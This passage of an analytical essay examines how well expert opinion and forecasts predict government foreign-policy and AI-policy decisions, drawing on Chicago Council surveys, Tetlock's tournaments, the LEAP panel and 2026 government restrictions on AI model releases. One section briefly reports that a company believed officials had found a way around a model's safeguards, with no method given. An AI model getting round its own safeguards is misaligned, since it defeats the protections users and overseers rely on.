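The new consensus was never complete either. In July 2019, about 100 scholars, former officials and business figures signed an open letter against treating China as an enemy, and more than 100 people signed a reply urging Trump to stay on course. Trump has since moved closer to Xi. The Korea Times reported that allies had new doubts about that relationship after the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) doubted, though, that the meeting would resolve the disputes between the US and China over trade and AI.

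### Horizon, turnover and rivals

| Case | Horizon | Party turnover | Rival experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Arms build-up within about four years, a new arms treaty after eleven | Reagan's victory put a leading critic in the White House | An official panel gave the critics standing |
| SDI, 1983 | No shield after ten years | Clinton ended a programme that Congress had already cut | Few, but enough for supporters to cite |
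| Missile-defence treaty, 2002 | Lasted thirty years | Survived three changes of party and ended after the fourth | Rumsfeld's commission, whose chairman then took office |
| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 | Adopted within months | Survived the change of 1993 | Little organised opposition from experts |
| Abolition appeal, 2007 | Presidential support after two years, no treaty limits after nineteen | Biden extended New START, and it expired under Trump | Former officials who defended deterrence |
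| Iraq war, 2003 | Scholars' view ignored at first, withdrawal after eight years | Obama's victory helped | Supporters of the war already held office |
| Engagement with China | Lasted about 45 years | Brought the change forward, but both parties accepted it | Long-standing critics, later joined by former insiders |

These cases were chosen because they are famous and because people have written about the experts involved, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts' views become policy or how long a typical consensus lasts. They probably make agreement look more fragile than it is, since scholars have less reason to write about a policy that experts and officials have both supported for decades without dispute.

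## How closely do officials' preferences follow those of experts in surveys?

Historians tend to write about policies that experts and officials fought over. Surveys also cover less disputed subjects, because pollsters routinely ask about matters such as foreign aid and troop levels. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Jacobs and Page (2005) used three decades of such surveys to test whose views officials shared. Officials agreed closely with experts. But in the strictest version of the test, which accounted for officials' own earlier views, experts' earlier views did not detectably improve predictions of what officials later thought.

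### The surveys

Every four years from 1974 to 2002, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation now called the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, surveyed the American public and a sample of "foreign policy leaders". The leaders included officials from the administration, the House and the Senate, along with business executives, union leaders, educators and think-tank staff. Jacobs and Page's data include 2,916 interviews with leaders, about 365 per survey.

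Jacobs and Page worked with 567 questions that the Council had asked in identical words. For each question, they compared the percentage of officials who took a given position with the percentage in each other group who did. The Council repeated 252 of the questions four years later, so they could also compare one group's earlier answers with another's later ones.

The sample of officials is the weakest part of the data. *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, a later paper by the same two political scientists, Page and Jacobs, reports that the Council interviewed about 78 officials per survey, mostly members of Congress and middle-level bureaucrats. The Council chose them for the posts they held, not at random. Even a random sample of 78 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on an evenly divided question. But Page and Jacobs found that officials'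 answers usually matched the positions and actions of their institutions, so the surveys seem a reasonable measure of policy positions below the very top of government.

### Agreement at the same time

The 2004 working-paper version of the article reported the correlation between each group's answers and officials' answers in the same survey. The last column shows the square of each correlation.

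| Group | Correlation with officials | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Business leaders | 0.91 | 83% |
| Think-tank staff | 0.90 | 81% |
| Educators | 0.90 | 81% |
| General public | 0.77 | 59% |

Accounting for 81% of the variation still leaves room for large mistakes on single questions. Suppose that officials' support varies across questions with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). A forecaster who knew only the experts' answers, and used them as well as possible, would have a typical error of

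$$25 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 11 \text{ points}.$$

A forecaster who used the public's answers to predict officials' answers would typically be off by about 16 points. If 55% of experts favour something, the forecaster can't say with any confidence whether most officials do too.

Officials' and experts' views can also be highly correlated yet consistently far apart. If officials were 15 points keener than experts on every proposal, the correlation would still be 1. Comparisons with the public show how much this can matter. On a larger set of 1,153 questions from the same surveys, Page and Jacobs found that officials and the public differed by at least 10 points on 73%, and most of those differences were 20 points or more. On 26% of the questions, the two majorities were on opposite sides. Small samples explain little of this. If officials and the public had the same views on an evenly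 divided question, a random sample of 78 officials would produce a 10-point gap only about one time in twelve.

Page and Jacobs think such gaps matter even when majorities of both groups agree. If 90% of officials and 60% of citizens want to increase aid to some country, the average official probably wants a larger increase than the average citizen. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who sees 90% of experts and 60% of officials supporting a safety rule should probably expect officials to settle for a weaker one.

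### From agreement to prediction

Jacobs and Page used several regression models, which are easiest to follow in order of difficulty.

The simplest analysis compares officials with one group at a time, in the same survey, and gives the correlations in the table. Every group looks influential, because its correlation with officials also reflects views it shares with the other groups.

A second model includes all the groups at once to test whether officials are keener on proposals that experts like more, when support among business, labour and the public is the same. This removes some of the double counting, but it can't show whether officials follow experts or experts follow officials, since everyone answered at about the same time.

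The third model replaces the groups' current answers with their answers from the previous survey. Officials' views in 1982 can't have influenced what think-tank staff said in 1978. The correlations with officials' views were only somewhat weaker than those within a single survey. But experts' answers in 1978 also resembled officials' answers that year, so the later correlations may have arisen because officials kept the same views.

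The most demanding model deals with this by adding officials' own earlier answers:

$$P_t = a + c\,P_{t-1} + b_1 B_{t-1} + b_2 T_{t-1} + b_3 D_{t-1} + b_4 L_{t-1} + b_5 M_{t-1} + e_t.$$

$P_t$ is the share of officials in favour now, and $P_{t-1}$ is the share four years before. The other letters stand for the earlier support of business leaders ($B$), think tanks ($T$), educators ($D$), labour ($L$) and the mass public ($M$), and $e_t$ is the part the model does not explain. In the working paper, the coefficients for think tanks and educators were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experts' earlier views therefore did not detectably help to predict officials' current views once officials' own views four years earlier were known.

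Expert opinion therefore predicted officials' later views no better than assuming those views would stay the same. Officials' views were stable even though the presidency changed parties during four of the seven intervals between surveys.

This result does not rule out expert influence. If experts had persuaded officials before the first of the two surveys, officials' answers to that survey would already reflect it. The model would also miss the influence of experts who changed their own minds and persuaded officials between the surveys. The test may also be too weak to detect a modest effect. If overlap between the groups' views multiplied the variance of a coefficient by ten, and the model explained 75% of the variation, a test with 252 questions would miss a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations about two times in three.

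The published article is more favourable to experts. In it, Jacobs and Page conclude that internationally oriented business leaders have the heaviest and most consistent influence, followed by experts. Labour has less influence and the public considerably less, except under particular conditions. This order generally holds for economic, military and diplomatic questions, with some differences between the House, the Senate and the executive branch.

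Part of the contrast may come from how experts were grouped. Think tanks and educators have very similar views, so a model that includes them separately splits their estimated effect, and neither group's share may be statistically significant. Jacobs and Page also combined them into a single expert variable, which avoids this problem.

### A difference of one hundredth

Business leaders' correlation with officials was only 0.01 higher than that of either expert group. In a regression, a difference that small can turn into a big lead. Suppose that experts' and business leaders' answers have a correlation of 0.95 with each other (another invented figure). If they are the only two groups in the model, their standardised weights are

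$$b_B = \frac{0.91 - 0.95 \times 0.90}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.56, \qquad b_E = \frac{0.90 - 0.95 \times 0.91}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.36.$$

Business appears to have more than 1.5 times as much influence as experts. If the correlations were reversed, with 0.91 for experts and 0.90 for business, the weights would swap and experts would appear more influential.

This happens because questions on which business and experts agree can't show which of them officials are following. The weights therefore depend on the few questions where the two groups differ, and some of those differences are due to chance in who answered the survey. Measurement error also matters, because a regression tends to overstate the weight of whichever group the survey measures more accurately. The finding that elites resemble officials more than the public does is much more reliable than the ranking of one elite above another.

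The groups also share members. The *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) covered 291 people who had held fairly senior posts in security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. About 62% had also worked in the private sector, 38% at a university and 29% at a think tank or private foundation. Only 8% of those contacted replied, and the outside jobs may have come before or after their time in government. Still, someone who had held all of these jobs could have answered the Chicago Council's surveys in different years as an executive, an educator, a think-tank fellow and an official.

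### Business behind both

Jacobs and Page qualify their own ranking by warning that business may influence the experts. Companies and their foundations pay for much policy research and also lobby officials directly. If business influenced both groups, experts and officials would agree even if officials never listened to experts.

The invented correlation of 0.95 between experts and business shows why this is hard to rule out. If business were the only connection between experts and officials, their correlation would be $0.95 \times 0.91 \approx 0.86$, close to the 0.90 that Jacobs and Page observed. Business alone could therefore produce nearly all of the agreement. Equally, if experts were the only connection between business and officials, the correlation between those two would be $0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.86$, against an observed 0.91.

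In *Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002*, Luther-Davies, Doniec and colleagues (2020) studied business influence by coding the positions of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York membership organisation, on 295 foreign-policy issues and comparing them with what the government did. The preferences of the Council and of affluent citizens predicted policy, but the positions of interest groups, including business lobbies, did not. The researchers conclude that companies influence foreign policy through the foundations, think tanks and discussion groups they finance, as well as through lobbying.

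One of their historical examples is a study group that the Council on Foreign Relations set up during the Second World War. In October 1940 the group argued that American prosperity required open trade with the western hemisphere, the British Empire and the Far East. Government archives suggest that officials had accepted this outlook by 1942.

The same evidence fits Haas's account of expert persuasion almost as well. Academic specialists usually led the study groups and wrote up their conclusions, and business leaders and current or former officials attended. Council members also took many senior government jobs. The Council's preferences may have predicted policy because it represented companies, because its specialists were persuasive, or because some of its members made policy.

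Studies of this kind have a further problem, which *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) identifies in research on whether American policy follows the rich or the poor. Much of that research looked only at proposals on which the two groups disagreed, an intuitive choice because the other proposals can't be used to tell which group policy follows. Enns shows that this choice introduces Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole.

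Looking only at proposals on which experts and the public disagree can exaggerate experts' influence on officials. Suppose officials give experts' views 55% of the weight and the public's views 45%. If 60% of experts and 40% of the public favour one proposal, and the figures are reversed on another, officials' support will be 51% on the first and 49% on the second. Officials will seem to follow the experts and go against the public, although they give the two nearly equal weight. Luther-Davies and colleagues didn't restrict their data in this way, but Enns presents evidence that other common methods can be just as misleading.

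A forecaster needs to know when officials will disagree with experts, but can do without knowing who influences whom. If business influences both groups, experts' views should predict officials' views worst on issues where business leaders disagree with the experts. This possibility is a reason to survey executives too.

### How different are elites from everyone else?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that scholars often overstate gaps between elites and the public, so the public's lower correlation with officials may not mean that experts and officials share some understanding that ordinary people lack. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that he matched 1,504 questions from parallel surveys of the public and foreign-policy leaders, with answers from 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members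 of the public. The raw correlation between the two groups ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986.

This is consistent with the gaps that Page and Jacobs counted. Officials do differ from the average citizen, but much of the difference seems to come from their backgrounds. In some years, members of the public with similar backgrounds resemble foreign-policy leaders about as closely as think-tank staff resemble officials. The leaders in Kertzer's data include experts as well as officials, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, part of the experts' 0.90 agreement with officials may reflect education and social position more than knowledge of the subject.

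Kertzer also collected experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. The two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests. If officials react to information much as other people do, a forecaster could test arguments cheaply on the public.

Guntermann and Lenz are more cautious. They dropped 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, such as placebo tests, and pooled similar ones. The share with a significant difference rose to 21 of 90. Few of the experiments had affected anyone's answers, and an experiment with no effect can't show that two groups respond alike. Elites reacted significantly in only 30 cases, and in 19 of those their reaction differed from the public's. That 63% is probably too high, because choosing cases where elites reacted strongly also selects some where they did so by chance. Guntermann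 and Lenz did confirm that the two groups have similar attitudes. Among participants who had received no treatment, elites' and ordinary people's answers had a correlation of 0.87, on topics that went beyond foreign policy.

Elites may not notice the gaps that do exist. Furnas reports in the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* that unelected policy elites overestimate how much the public agrees with them. Someone who wants to follow public opinion but judges it by what colleagues think will keep following colleagues. That could help explain why Page and Jacobs found that the gap had not narrowed in 28 years.

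### The leader surveys since 2014

The Chicago Council revived its paired surveys in 2014. In *2014 Opinion Leaders Survey*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues found that leaders and the public of both parties largely agreed on the main threats and on an active American role abroad. The parties disagreed more about methods. For example, most Republican leaders supported using force to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, while Democratic leaders opposed it. On such questions, an average across all leaders predicts little, and a forecaster has to know which party will be in power.

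In 2016, knowing which party would win the presidency was not enough to predict trade policy from a survey of leaders. For *2016 Opinion Leader Survey*, Smeltz, Friedhoff and colleagues questioned 484 leaders between late August and late October. Half were Democrats and only 17% were Republicans, so the researchers reported each party's answers separately. A forecaster who expected a Republican victory could have used the Republican answers alone, but these mostly matched the Democratic answers on alliances and the benefits of trade. Three days after taking office, Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. More than a hundred Republican foreign-policy professionals had publicly refused to vote for him, so the survey drew on a profession he had reason to avoid when making appointments.

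The 2016 surveys also show how much "agreement" depends on the measure. Leaders and the public broadly agreed on alliances, trade and an active role abroad that year, but Kertzer's raw correlation was also at its lowest. Smeltz and colleagues found gaps on the subjects Trump campaigned on: leaders were much more convinced than the public that trade creates jobs, and Republican leaders were far less worried about immigration than Republican voters.

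Some later surveys reached more people. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *2020 Opinion Leaders Survey* covered 781 leaders, and *2022 Opinion Leaders Survey*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, covered 493. The council reported that in 2022 leaders and the public agreed about how to respond if China invaded Taiwan, but they divided more along party lines over climate change, vaccines for other countries and global hunger.

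The newer surveys are poorly suited to repeating Jacobs and Page's test. So few business, labour and religious leaders replied in 2014 and 2016 that the researchers had to give each reply a very large weight. They advise caution about results for those groups, and this would apply to any ranking of business above experts. They also warn against treating the leaders' answers as the views of elected officials.

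### When officials have no settled view

Aid, tariffs and troop levels are old subjects on which officials have party positions and often years of their own statements to defend. The 252 repeated questions probably exaggerate this stability, because pollsters tend to drop questions about issues that have changed completely after four years.

When a technology is new, officials' earlier answers should predict their later ones less well, which leaves more room for experts' answers to improve the prediction. Suppose officials' answers have a correlation of only 0.4 with their own answers four years later, while experts' earlier answers have a correlation of 0.5 with officials' later answers and 0.3 with officials' earlier ones. Officials' earlier answers alone would then explain 16% of the variation in their later ones, and adding the experts' answers would double that to 32%. But experts' views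 may be unsettled too. If their answers had a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.5 with officials' later ones, adding them would raise the share by less than one percentage point. We can't tell from the Chicago surveys which case is more realistic.

Leaving out undecided officials can also make survey results misleading. Page and Jacobs excluded "don't know" answers from their percentages, which does little harm when nearly everyone has a view. But 38% of the Ohio legislators polled were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Suppose that 38 of 100 officials have no opinion on a licensing law, and 60% of those with an opinion support it. If the undecided later split three to one against, support will fall from 60% to about 47% without anyone changing their mind. Experts who correctly predicted the fall would wrongly appear to have predicted that officials would change their minds.

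Business influence may also be harder to separate from expertise in surveys about AI. The Chicago Council could interview executives and academics as separate groups, but many leading AI specialists work for the companies that governments would regulate, so a survey could reasonably count them as either business representatives or experts.

Researchers also tend to add a new subject to their surveys only after officials have begun to discuss it. In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Avey and colleagues began asking current and former officials to pick the three most important foreign-policy issues from a list of twelve. The list did not include AI. The rising power of China was the most common choice, at 74%, and 34% chose cybersecurity.

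## How well do experts forecast what governments will do?

The Chicago surveys recorded what leaders wanted governments to do. A forecaster can instead ask experts what they think governments will do, which avoids mistaking 70% support among experts for a 70% chance that something will happen. This only helps if experts predict politics well, and the best-known study of the subject found that most do not.

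### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). Some accounts put the total at about 82,000 predictions, probably because they count each rating separately.

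Tetlock compared the experts' predictions with random guessing and with simple rules that predicted more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than the rules, and formal statistical models did best. The rules resemble the persistence forecast, which experts' preferences did not detectably improve in Jacobs and Page's strictest test.

The more accurate experts differed from the others in how they thought. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Tetlock called the less accurate group hedgehogs. They applied one big idea to many subjects, were quick to call things certain or impossible, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". The more accurate group, the foxes, drew on many sources and methods and often said "maybe". The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes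 and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Foxes predicted better inside their own specialities than outside them, but hedgehogs, surprisingly, predicted worse inside theirs.

Overconfidence alone can make a knowledgeable person score worse than a coin. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox both back the same side on ten yes-or-no questions, and six of them turn out their way. The hedgehog was 95% sure each time and the fox 60% sure. Their Brier scores are

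$$0.6(0.05)^2 + 0.4(0.95)^2 \approx 0.36 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6(0.4)^2 + 0.4(0.6)^2 = 0.24.$$

The hedgehog picked the right side more often than not and still lost to the coin, which scores 0.25.

Gardner and Tetlock think that political forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper. If so, a professor of AI policy may be little better than a well-informed outsider at predicting next year's legislation. But the experts Tetlock studied worked alone, which Gardner and Tetlock concede is hardly ideal. His questions were also mostly about topics such as elections, economic growth and wars, and presumably very few were about officials' opinions of a new technology.

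### What the tournaments changed

In 2011, a research agency of the American intelligence community began a forecasting tournament among five teams. Tetlock's team, Good Judgment, won. It recruited 2,400 volunteers, measured their thinking styles, tested ways to improve their forecasts and combined those forecasts statistically. Some volunteers, whom the team called superforecasters, did well year after year. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the project had changed how he saw his earlier findings because it suggested that forecasting talent can be found and developed.

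A forecaster should therefore choose people more for their prediction records than for their credentials, and combine their answers. But most of those records come from questions that closed within about a year, and questions in newer contests often close even sooner. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run tournaments in which every question closed within four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, lean towards the shortest horizons. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasting to weather forecasting, where skill is real but fades within days. AI planners usually need to look years ahead, and someone who is excellent at forecasting four months ahead may have no advantage at eight years.

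A 2022 tournament covers part of this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. It is not yet known whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, but the institute plans to find out when the questions for 2030 resolve.

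### When will a government restrict an AI release?

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked for forecasts roughly every month since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, 119 of whom work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. An expert's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. Across 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But individual experts differ a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

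In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

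Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and they took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also cited enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later date thought that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

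### The June 2026 directive

Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the problem narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

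This looks very much like what the panel had been asked to predict, but it didn't count because the question was about a system's initial release and Anthropic had already released both models.

A harder case followed within two weeks. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, then released the model to the public on July 9, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

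The timing fits the panel's question, but a request may not count as a restriction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval, which sounds less voluntary than a request. Officials had also just shown, with Anthropic, what they could do to a company whose release worried them. The institute said it would follow news about GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met its criteria.

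Small changes in wording would change the answer for both events.

| What the question requires | Anthropic, June 12 | OpenAI, June 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A government restricts a system's initial public release | No | Arguable |
| A government legally requires a company to limit access, before or after release | Yes | Probably not |
| A government gets a company to limit access by any means | Yes | Yes |

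Other forecasters have used similar wordings. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a small play-money prediction market, requires a legal order but accepts one issued after release. Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay or withdraw a model* is to be judged by the "spirit" of the question, which avoids absurd results but means traders must guess what its author will decide.

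The score depends heavily on whether "restrict" includes a firm request. If the OpenAI request counts, the median expert's forecast of 25% by 2028 has a Brier score of 0.56. If it doesn't, and nothing else that counts happens by then, the score is 0.06. Counting the request would make the forecast look even worse on timing, because a 25% chance spread evenly up to the end of 2028 leaves only about 0.4% for the fifteen days between the end of the survey and the request.

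Another reason for caution is that the panel's question can miss views policymakers already hold. According to an Axios report quoted in the second Manifold market, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the export-control letter when that failed. They already held the position that the question was designed to detect, but acted on it too late to be counted.

### A vote share reported as a probability

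LEAP had a different wording problem in 2025. The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but its first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts saw of "rapid" progress by 2030. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two numbers can be far apart.

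Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it anyway if it were not. If the expert puts the chance of rapid progress at $p$, the share of panelists to expect is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should answer 36%, and one who answers 23% may believe the chance is only about 4%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

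The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, because scoring a forecast of "rapid progress" requires someone to decide eventually whether it happened, and a panel vote is one way to decide. titotal accepted that the problem affected one question out of 18, though that question was among the few about AI progress in general. A forecast of officials' views could easily have the same flaw. For example, 45% could be a good answer to "What share of senators will support licensing?" but a terrible answer to the similar-sounding question "How likely is a majority of senators to support licensing?"

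### If there is an accident

Foreign-policy experts are pessimistic about international rules for AI. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, mostly among its own members. It drew 362 responses, some partial. More than 80% of respondents rated the coherence of AI governance in 2035 below the midpoint of a 100-point scale, and the median rating was 29. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI.

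More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding international treaty. In a separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that respondents called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". That goes further than what respondents were asked. They gave a conditional forecast, judging what an accident would do if it happened, not how likely one was. The answer about a treaty is close to true by definition, since a binding treaty *is* more coherent governance.

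Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one requires the probability of the condition, and LEAP's ninth wave supplies a rough one. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if such an event did occur, a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about 31% by 2035. Now suppose that coherent governance has a 10% chance without such an event and a 40% chance after one (both figures are invented). The overall chance is

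$$0.31 \times 0.40 + 0.69 \times 0.10 \approx 19\%.$$

So experts can be right that an accident would transform policy, and coherent governance can still be unlikely.

The Council's survey will also be hard to score. Nobody has defined what a coherence of 29 would look like in 2035, so almost any outcome short of a world regulator or complete chaos could seem to confirm it. The results also depend on who answered. About 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave an age were 65 or older. Answers differed by age on at least one question. 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

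### What European experts expected in 2024

An older survey can be checked against some later events. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi run in spring 2024, as the EU was completing its AI Act. A Policy Delphi is a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements about policy. Of the 203 specialists invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. They were mostly academics, think-tank and NGO staff, and officials from the European Commission and Parliament, with very few people from industry.

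The researchers asked about probability and desirability separately, and the experts distinguished between them. Most experts (86%) thought strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade would be desirable, but only 28% thought them likely.

Asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, 82% of respondents were neutral or thought it unlikely. Ojanen and colleagues count this among the findings that later events supported. But 41% of respondents chose "neutral", which is not a prediction, so the 82% figure is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. The support has also become less clear since they wrote, because the American directive of June 2026 took two leading models away from every user for 18 days. That restriction was severe, though brief and limited to one company.

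The panel gave less warning of the EU's change of direction. In 2025 the European Commission responded to growing international competition by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and loosen digital rules. No rating question in the survey covered whether the EU would loosen its rules. The experts were more worried about the power of large companies than about strict rules. Only 14% named overly strict regulation among the EU's three most important gaps, while 55% named the concentration of power in large American companies. And 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself.

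The experts came closer in their written comments. They stressed that the Act's future depended less on its text than on whether authorities would have the money and political commitment to enforce it, and several complained that the Commission had enforced its privacy law weakly. Ojanen and colleagues argue that the Omnibus could remove some of the tools that enforcement needs. The panel had therefore identified enforcement as the Act's weakness, but it didn't predict that the Commission itself would put enforcement at risk. Including Commission and Parliament staff didn't help, perhaps because nobody asked them about this.

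### Few scored questions

Few forecasts of AI policy have both clear criteria and known outcomes. The 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions covered several kinds of risk and can't show how well anyone predicts AI legislation. LEAP's question about restricted releases could remain open for years. The Delphi and the Council's survey used rating scales instead of probabilities, so their answers can't be given Brier scores.

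Scoring experts properly also takes many questions. A forecaster might give every event a 70% chance when such events really happen 60% of the time. The observed rate over $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/n}$, so $n$ must be nearly 100 before the 10-point gap is about twice the standard error. A single legislature seldom makes 100 separate decisions about AI that are worth forecasting, and the ones it makes are rarely independent.

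Expert forecasts of American politics are better documented. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has measured the pessimism in its experts' forecasts of political events. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives both the experts' median and a figure corrected for that pessimism. Experts who are wrong in a consistent direction can still be useful once someone knows the direction and size of the error, but nobody yet knows either for AI policy.

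### Errors about the technology

A forecast of AI policy contains a forecast of AI. Officials are more likely to restrict a release if models can do alarming things, so an expert who misjudges the technology will misjudge the policy, even with a perfect understanding of politics. Suppose that an expert sees a 25% chance of fast progress by 2030, and thinks the chance of a government restriction is 80% with fast progress and 40% without it. The overall forecast is

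$$0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 50\%,$$

the same as the panel's median. If the chance of fast progress should have been 60%, the forecast should have been 64%. The two kinds of error can also cancel. An expert who expects AI to advance too slowly, but governments to react too quickly, may give a good forecast for bad reasons.

Some evidence suggests that experts have expected AI to advance too slowly. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics questions. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast for 2030 therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

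One such result doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated, because events that calibrated forecasters rate at 20% should happen about one time in five. The proof is still some evidence of poor calibration. If the panel were timid, so that the events it rated at 20% actually happened half the time, the proof would be 2.5 times as likely as it would be if the panel were calibrated. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally plausible should now put the chance that the panel is timid at about 71%. But everybody noticed this case because it was spectacular, and a fair test would also include the questions on which nothing happened.

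Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by year-end. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts and superforecasters made the same mistake in 2022.

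A single mistake about the speed of AI progress could explain all of these misses, so they aren't independent. But that mistake would also affect every policy forecast that depends on what AI can do. The panel has adjusted only a little. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters, who started lower, moved about twice as far.

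## What do surveys of experts and officials on AI measure?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the Council on Foreign Relations mostly asked experts what they expect to happen. Other researchers have asked people who work in or near government what they believe about AI and what they want governments to do about it. These answers matter to forecasters because some of the respondents may one day make those decisions. How much forecasters can learn from the answers depends on who replied and how the researchers worded the questions.

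### National-security professionals

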